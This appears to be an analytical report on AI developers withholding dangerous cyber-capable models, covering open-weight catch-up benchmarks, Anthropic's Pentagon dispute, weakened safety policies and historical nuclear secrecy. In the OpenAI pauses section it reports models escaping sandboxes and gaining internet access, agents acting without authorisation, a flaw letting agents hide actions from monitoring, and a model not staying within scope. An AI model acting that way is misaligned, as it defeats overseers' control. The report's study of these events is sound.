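Within weeks, people began claiming that GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos at finding bugs, a claim that SecureWorld's *Alert* examines. The independent evidence was a test by the security company Semgrep on a single type of website flaw, in which one user can reach another user's data by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored roughly 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32 to 37%. Finding one common type of flaw is a much narrower ability than attacking a whole network.

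Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came closer to the strongest American models than GLM-5.2 did. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and promised to release its weights by 27 July. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the range once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, provided someone first gave it access and told it to attack, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

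ExploitBench showed a wider gap. Kimi K3 scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%, but its whole score was partial credit, and it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. Someone relying on it would often have got only part of the way to a working attack.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the model had the best score of any model on the CyberGym benchmark in Z.ai's own tests. Epoch AI regards CyberGym as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as the test allows, so the top score means less than it seems to.

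Anthropic then ran its own test of GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but it also had a reason not to show that a free Chinese model nearly equalled its own.

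These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Mythos Preview's 56 successes were 14% of attempts, whereas UK AISI and CAISI reported that the strongest models succeeded on almost half the flaws. Either those models were far ahead of Mythos Preview, or Anthropic tested under tighter conditions. If the conditions were tighter, an easier test might separate two models that look equal at 12% and 14%.

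GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader tests. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it led the open models on Epoch AI's index, but the best closed models had reached the same score 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that was in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed in its April form.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its overall success rate was at most 23%, which would have required success on every attempt at those three. Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs on the same benchmark, though the comparison assumes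 that both models faced the same scenarios.

Irregular also found evidence that memorisation may have raised some of the high scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, and text it had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. V8 is also open source, so memorisation may have helped on ExploitBench. However, Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, and it is unclear whether open or closed models gain more from it.

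### Calculating the delay

The answer therefore depends on what counts as a match. The table measures from 7 April and assumes that Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights on schedule.

| What the open model must do | First to do it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "The Last Ones" at least once in ten attempts | Kimi K3, about 27 July | A little over 3½ months |
| Write about as many full exploits for Chrome's V8 engine | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | Just under 5 months |
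| Equal Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 fell short | More than 4½ months |

Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February, and counting from that date would add six weeks to every row. That version was probably weaker than the announced one, so April is the fairer starting point.

The most demanding standard is also the most relevant to a complete attack, and nobody had clearly met it by December. If Barry's figure for the lag is right, an open model would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or early November. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, and the model's early scores suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this sort of work.

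An open-weight equal of Mythos Preview was plausible by December, but a test from 23 November could not establish that one existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security built websites with 14 planted flaws each and ran seven AI models through its own attack system. Of the two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. None of the five closed models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. But A Security tested nothing from Anthropic, and small websites are much simpler than a corporate network.

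### How much of the delay came from restraint

AISI found that open models lagged 4 to 7 months behind models such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had sold those models to anyone, so open developers needed that long to catch up even when nobody held back. GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview on exploit writing after nearly five months, which is within the same range. On this evidence, most of the delay would have happened without any restraint.

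Restraint could still have added some delay by holding up distillation, which may account for about half of the progress Chinese developers have made in catching up. Rivals who wanted to distil a Claude model of this class had to wait from 7 April until Fable 5 appeared on 9 June. If Fable 5 was as useful for distillation as Mythos Preview would have been, Anthropic's restriction could have delayed them by nine weeks at most.

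The real effect could lie on either side of that. Safeguards that stop Fable 5 from answering requests for exploits would also keep a rival's student model from learning those skills, which would extend the effect past June. But Anthropic's description of what Mythos Preview could do may have encouraged rivals to put more work into hacking skills, and Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 for them. No one can observe how fast Moonshot and Z.ai would have moved if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April. As a rough guess, Anthropic's restraint contributed between zero and about two months of delay.

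Anthropic's choice may have mattered more for direct misuse. Between April and late July, criminals could not download any model comparable to Mythos Preview or buy access to Mythos Preview itself. A general release with the safeguards available in April would have let any customer try to get around them.

### What defenders did with the time

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded, using the standard identifiers the industry assigns to flaws once they are reported and confirmed. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the count to keep rising because a flaw can take weeks to appear in public records.

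Several partners praised Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as an elite security researcher, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

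The increase may be due more to money than to the model. Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. Organisations that spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any competent tool. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and software and compare the results.

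The closest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that many people and several AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in its code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is unusually well tested, so most other software probably had more flaws left to find. But the result suggests that careful teams could have done much of this work before April with models already on sale.

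Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it could better judge which ones were serious and raised fewer false alarms. It could often prove that a suspected flaw was real by writing a working exploit. This saves a lot of time for maintainers who would otherwise have to check each report by hand. The benefit is smaller than that of finding flaws no earlier model could find, but more maintainers would notice it.

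Months of early access did not make the partners' products secure. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla publishes the code for a repair before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaw from the repair, then built a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments. A similar effort against Chrome failed.

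Glasswing's early access helps defenders only if their repairs reach users before attackers have a model that can exploit the flaws. Until users install the update, each public repair gives attackers a hint about the flaw, so a burst of repairs gives them many hints at once. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and releasing updates faster.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, citing the little visible harm in the month or more since GLM-5.3 became public. He became less sure after a rush of critical flaws that people called "Black October", as he explains in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He still largely stands by his view, and points out that an exploit is only one step in an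 attack, since the attacker also has to lure victims to the page that carries it.

The calm in September is weaker evidence than Lambert first took it to be. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and its rivals, while a leak in April would have come before that work. GLM-5.3 also scores below Mythos Preview on broader tests. The turbulence in October is also inconclusive, because a rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are doing well, and Lambert does not show that open models caused the attacks.

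Defenders still had flaws to fix. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that in November a new OpenAI model had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, seven months after Mozilla's browser became part of the Glasswing effort. OpenAI also limited this model to selected customers at first. Some security researchers objected that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers could use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The delay gives defenders without access more time to fix flaws, but they can't use the model to help them do it.

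## What holding back has cost AI developers

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview probably delayed other developers by two months at most. Whether that was worth doing depends partly on what Anthropic lost by it. What people usually call "competitive disadvantage" covers four losses, and a developer can suffer one without the others. It can lose revenue because customers buy from a rival. It can lose the favour of a government that wanted what it refused to supply. It can lose staff and investors to a company with better prospects. It can also lose influence over the rules that will later apply to everyone.

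### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly while ordinary customers could not buy its strongest model. The company said its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was more than $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. At the May rate, it was taking in nearly $4 billion a month. A year earlier, TIME had put its annualised revenue at over $2 billion.

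This growth doesn't show that restraint was free, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without it. If a general release would have lifted the May figure to $52 billion, for example, then Anthropic was losing revenue at a rate of $5 billion a year, or almost $0.9 billion over nine weeks, and its published figures would not show the loss.

The real loss could also have been close to zero. A company that already sells all its computing capacity can serve customers of a new model only by turning others away, and news of Mythos Preview may have drawn buyers to Anthropic's older models. The only cost with a public figure is up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, about 0.2% of a year's revenue at the May rate. But nine weeks is a short time, and a longer delay might have cost more. OpenAI was selling a comparable model by July, so customers who could not get the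 capability from Anthropic could have bought it there.

Anthropic also designs its safeguards so that customers barely notice them, which means it gives up little by adding them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "we really don't want to impact customers". Anthropic focused the new filters on weapons that could start a pandemic and did not try to block every lesser misuse.

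### Two limits on military use

A much more expensive case began in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no person involved. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

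The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to keep to them. The company could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The court found these threats hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

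Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth then made the formal designation under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court, and the courts disagreed, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

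| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Practical effect | Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and contractors may deal with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

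The dissenting judge in Washington thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

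### Whether the punishment was for the refusal

The two rulings imply different penalties for restraint. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The same two limits had been in force for two years, while officials gave the company high security clearances and praised its work. The private negotiations had stayed polite. The President and Hegseth acted the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement of refusal. A week after the ultimatum, the Pentagon's negotiator was still writing to Amodei that "we are very close here".

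The government replied that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the measures came only after Anthropic rejected the contract. The government also told the court that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly.

The appeals court did not need to decide what the government's motive was in order to find a supply chain risk. The majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse one in the middle of an operation. As evidence behind that fear, Steptoe mentions that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a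 possible military operation would breach its terms.

Judge Lin examined what appear to be the same two incidents and gave them little weight. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The other involved an operation that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation.

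If Lin is right, a developer that refuses quietly might lose only the contract. But nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the appeals court's reasoning, any such developer might qualify as a supply chain risk if the Pentagon came to distrust its judgement about which requests to refuse.

### Who took the work

The district court's order cites a press report that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection to run their AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) describes the terms as "any lawful use", the wording that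 Anthropic had rejected.

Some of the eight may have negotiated limits of their own, but outsiders cannot tell. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for releasing no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of two uses, but the Pentagon still got AI from rival developers. By June 2026 the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to its technology chief, cited by MeriTalk. Anthropic's court win in San Francisco did not reverse this, because the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. This is the clearest case in AI so far of rivals replacing what one developer withheld, and it took about two months. Anthropic never aimed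 to stop the Pentagon from obtaining AI, however, and had offered to help it move to another supplier.

### What the refusal cost

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In the court record, however, the billions are a forecast of what Anthropic would lose in 2026 if all the measures stood, including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. The measures were never all in full effect for long, because Judge Lin suspended the ones before her on 26 March.

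The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about dealing with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Even a loss of $5 billion would have been about a tenth of a year's revenue at the May rate. Anthropic could bear that, but a developer that earned most of its money from government work probably could not.

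Anthropic also kept some of the government's favour. In April, while the litigation continued, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos Preview. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. Anthropic had a capability that the government wanted and few others could supply, and this seems to have protected it from some of the consequences of its refusal.

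Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar punishment to Anthropic's, without prior findings or process. A developer considering a limit on military use now has to consider the risk of a government-wide ban as well as the value of the contract. This may discourage restraint even if Anthropic eventually wins.

### The export-control directive

In June 2026 the administration issued an export-control directive that barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the directive. While the directive was in force, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and met little resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*.

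OpenAI's model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. At the same time, OpenAI announced wider partnerships with organisations in seven foreign countries and the European Union, so it was seeking the kind of customer that Anthropic could not serve.

The White House did not explain why it treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. The directive may have been a penalty for Anthropic's earlier refusal, and Axios mentions reports that personality clashes contributed to it, but there are other possible explanations. The two models may not have been equally dangerous, since CyberGym is nearly saturated and one test cannot show that they were. OpenAI had aimed its update at security companies and researchers, while Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic had also spent two months telling the public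 how dangerous this class of model was, which gave officials a reason to act.

If those warnings did contribute, Anthropic suffered for its candour rather than for holding back, since by June it was trying to sell the model. A developer that publishes alarming test results may face controls that a less forthcoming rival avoids, even if their models are equally capable.

### Staff, investors and influence

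There is less evidence about staff, but most of it suggests that restraint helps a developer attract and keep them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon while their own employers were supplying the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic was founded by researchers who cared about safety and left OpenAI because they had become disillusioned with it. In late November 2026, Business Standard, relaying a report by Axios, described employees at both companies who doubted whether their most advanced internal models could be released safely. To such people, a developer that refuses to hold back may be a less attractive employer. However, signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs, and researchers who prefer speed have no reason to sign one.

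Anthropic listed its shares in November despite investors' worries. The listing is not evidence of what the company would have been worth without the dispute.

Influence over rules is harder to measure. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic, the company most opposed to it, is no longer a supplier and has lost its say in how the Pentagon uses AI, at least for now. But access to Mythos was a major topic at the G7 summit in June. Foreign governments wanted that access, which gave Anthropic a hearing that a company with an ordinary product would not have had.

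### Promises that gave way

Developers can avoid some of these losses by weakening their commitments before those commitments start to hold them back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied its if-then commitments to numbered safety levels. Anthropic also promised to define each level before it built a model that reached the level below it.

In May 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a level 3 model without having met its original terms for level 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of dropping the promise with little notice. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also had a rough capability threshold for level 4, though not the detailed warning tests it had first promised. It added that it could not rewrite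 the policy at will because any change needed its board's approval. But the board is part of the company, and outsiders could find this change only in a marked-up file on Anthropic's website.

Version 3.0, the revision of February 2026, went further by dropping the unconditional pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It remained willing to burn a lead, in Carlsmith's terms, but not to drop out of the race. The company's reason was that less careful rivals would go ahead anyway.

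Critics had expected something like this. According to the Obsolete article, a safety researcher at a leading AI company said in early 2024 that voluntary commitments would work only until AI came close to human level, when competition would take over. The new condition also removes the pledge in the situation where people most wanted it, a close race with a dangerous model. On the other hand, a company that knows it would not keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly, and Anthropic did not immediately become less cautious after weakening its policy. Two months later it withheld Mythos Preview, although the policy did not require it to.

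OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. It would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, and having stronger protections than the rival is a weak standard if the rival has no safeguards.

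### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI nevertheless stopped work twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release.

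On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted at most eleven days. In the meantime, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut off internet access during training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses.

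Together the pauses took about 25 days. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during that time, the pauses would have used up only about an eighth of the American lead over Chinese developers. Closer American competitors could have gained more, though how much is unclear. Both pauses also served OpenAI's interests. Since the Hugging Face break-in in July, it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position might stop to repair its systems even if it did not care about the wider risks of AI.

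The repairs were also hard for outsiders to judge. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this by late October.

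OpenAI's other act of restraint that autumn probably cost more. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was given in internal tests. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and lost the revenue it expected from the release, although it could still sell the previous version. The company continued to develop dangerous capabilities, and in November it had a new hacking model ready for selected customers.

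### A race to the top, or marketing

Anthropic has long claimed that its restraint has benefits beyond its direct effects. The company argues that its scaling policy started a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build the best safety systems. As TIME describes the intended mechanism, a company that may not sell a model until its protections are ready will lose customers if they are late, so it has a commercial reason to finish them on time. Kaplan added that if Anthropic could restrain itself without an economic loss, others might follow.

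Other developers later showed similar restraint, at least on paper. Leading AI companies published policies like Anthropic's, and OpenAI limited its strongest hacking models to selected customers, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Z.ai planned a smaller step, a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic's example may not have caused these decisions, since companies facing the same danger and the same anxious governments might have made similar choices independently.

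Developers' safety practices were also weaker than their policies. Obsolete notes that in spring 2025 Google DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks, and that the Financial Times found OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Both companies already had their own policies. The commercial incentive that Anthropic describes also depends on a rule that the company cannot waive. If a pledge lapses whenever rivals are close, the company can sell a model before its protections are finished, so it has less reason to finish them.

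Sceptics think the restraint was partly for show. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* finds plenty of self-interest in Project Glasswing, because the partners would like to look responsible and a later general release slows rivals who want to copy the model. The article calls the arrangement a cartel, but says a cartel is preferable to waiting for regulators. Amodei has made a similar accusation against his competitors. In a 25 November post quoted by Business Standard, he described some of their talk about human control over AI as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and asked them to prove their commitment through their products.

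Restraint can be useful even if the motive is self-interested. Anthropic's theory of a race to the top requires such a motive, since companies will race to be safe only if they benefit from it. The charge that restraint is marketing matters more as a prediction that a company will hold back only while it loses little by doing so. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for nine weeks while its revenue was rising, which fits that prediction well. Its refusal of the Pentagon does not fit, because Anthropic had known the threatened penalty for three days and refused anyway. That refusal is also where the race to the top failed most plainly. DW reports that the Pentagon's May agreements left out Anthropic over its safety restrictions, while its competitors signed.

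## Nuclear technology: secrecy, test bans and safeguards

Long before AI developers, physicists had to deal with rivals who would not hold back. In January 1939 they learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release energy. They did not yet know whether each split also released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, which would allow a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the answer from Nazi Germany.

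### Szilard's appeal

Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

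On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the main French group, that a cable might follow asking him to withhold his results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, a much better-known physicist who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi mentioned that he was studying fission but didn't say that anyone wanted secrecy, so Joliot had reason to think Fermi would publish first. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

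Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he accepted a majority decision among the physicists involved and asked the *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* supported the plan.

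Joliot turned down the pact. He and his colleagues believed in open science, and they thought a bomb would take tons of natural uranium and many years. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which seemed to come from two refugees without the support of Fermi or any other leading physicist. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and therefore funding for research on nuclear power. A mistaken news release added to this worry by reporting that the Washington laboratory had already announced the French discovery. The laboratory had observed a different effect that could not sustain a chain reaction.

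On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. A British physicist warned his government, and three German physicists wrote to theirs. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain and Germany.

One team's decision had undone the restraint of all the others, as in the unilateralist's curse. But Joliot also feared losing a race, and Szilard's plan did little to ease that fear until it was too late. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had written to them.

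### The embargo of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans kept publishing. The American government's uranium committee let the physicists decide what to do about publication. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists for the publications they gave up, since they had careers to build.

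In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, a new element that can fuel a bomb, without noticing the connection to weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Other physicists would review each paper, and any that Breit held back would be published later with its original date. Within a few weeks the censorship was complete, although no law required it and the United States would not enter the war for another year and a half.

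Breit's plan was close to the one Joliot had rejected. By then France was falling to Germany, so few people still thought the danger was remote. The request also came from a recognised institution. Almost every important American paper passed through a few editors, so Breit did not need to trust hundreds of physicists individually.

### What the graphite figure was worth

The embargo's most famous secret was a measurement by Fermi and a student in spring 1940, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was plentiful, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so.

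In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from his own measurements that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020) attributes the German decision to drop graphite to this error. The German programme then relied on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted the supply. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

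Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data because both sides had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The table gives each graphite's neutron capture in millibarns, which measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron. It gives impurities as the amount of boron that would have the same effect.

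| Graphite | Capture, wartime figure | Capture, corrected | Impurities (parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American AGX | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American AGOT | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

American manufacturers could use an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, but Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Bothe was therefore right that the graphite available to him was impractical, although he was wrong about carbon itself because he had not detected the boron.

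Fermi's figure would have shown Bothe his mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later, and the programme still chose heavy water. Knowing for certain that pure graphite worked might have encouraged the Germans to look harder for it, so the secret may have had some value, but probably much less than Weart suggested. The secrecy also misled allied scientists in Britain, who followed the French exiles in preferring heavy water for reactors and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

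### What the silence gave away

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) finds that the letter was not decisive, because Soviet intelligence had already sent many reports.

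An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, noticed the same gap in the journals and asked agents abroad to find out where the research was going on. Readers could infer from the silence that other countries took the subject seriously, but they needed spies to learn the details. In September 1941 an agent in London reported that a British committee thought a bomb could be ready in two years. Stalin at first suspected disinformation. A year later, with German armies deep in Soviet territory, his government ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research.

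The Soviet project stayed small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible and Stalin gave the project everything it needed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, on 29 August 1949. Early American strategy had assumed the Soviet Union was about a decade from a usable weapon. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British and American bombs, noted in The New York Review of Books that Soviet scientists benefited from public information as well as from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

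Many American atomic scientists had expected the secret to leak. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued in 1945 that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, and wanted international control instead of secrecy. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan, but only after a system was in place to stop other countries from building them. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. According to Peierls, Stalin saw the plan as a way to make the American monopoly permanent, and would have rejected it even if it had given the Soviet Union a veto.

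### A moratorium without inspections

On 31 October 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same. Britain joined the pause. This was conditional restraint, in which each party holds back only as long as the others do. All three had just carried out many tests, so they gave up little by pausing at first.

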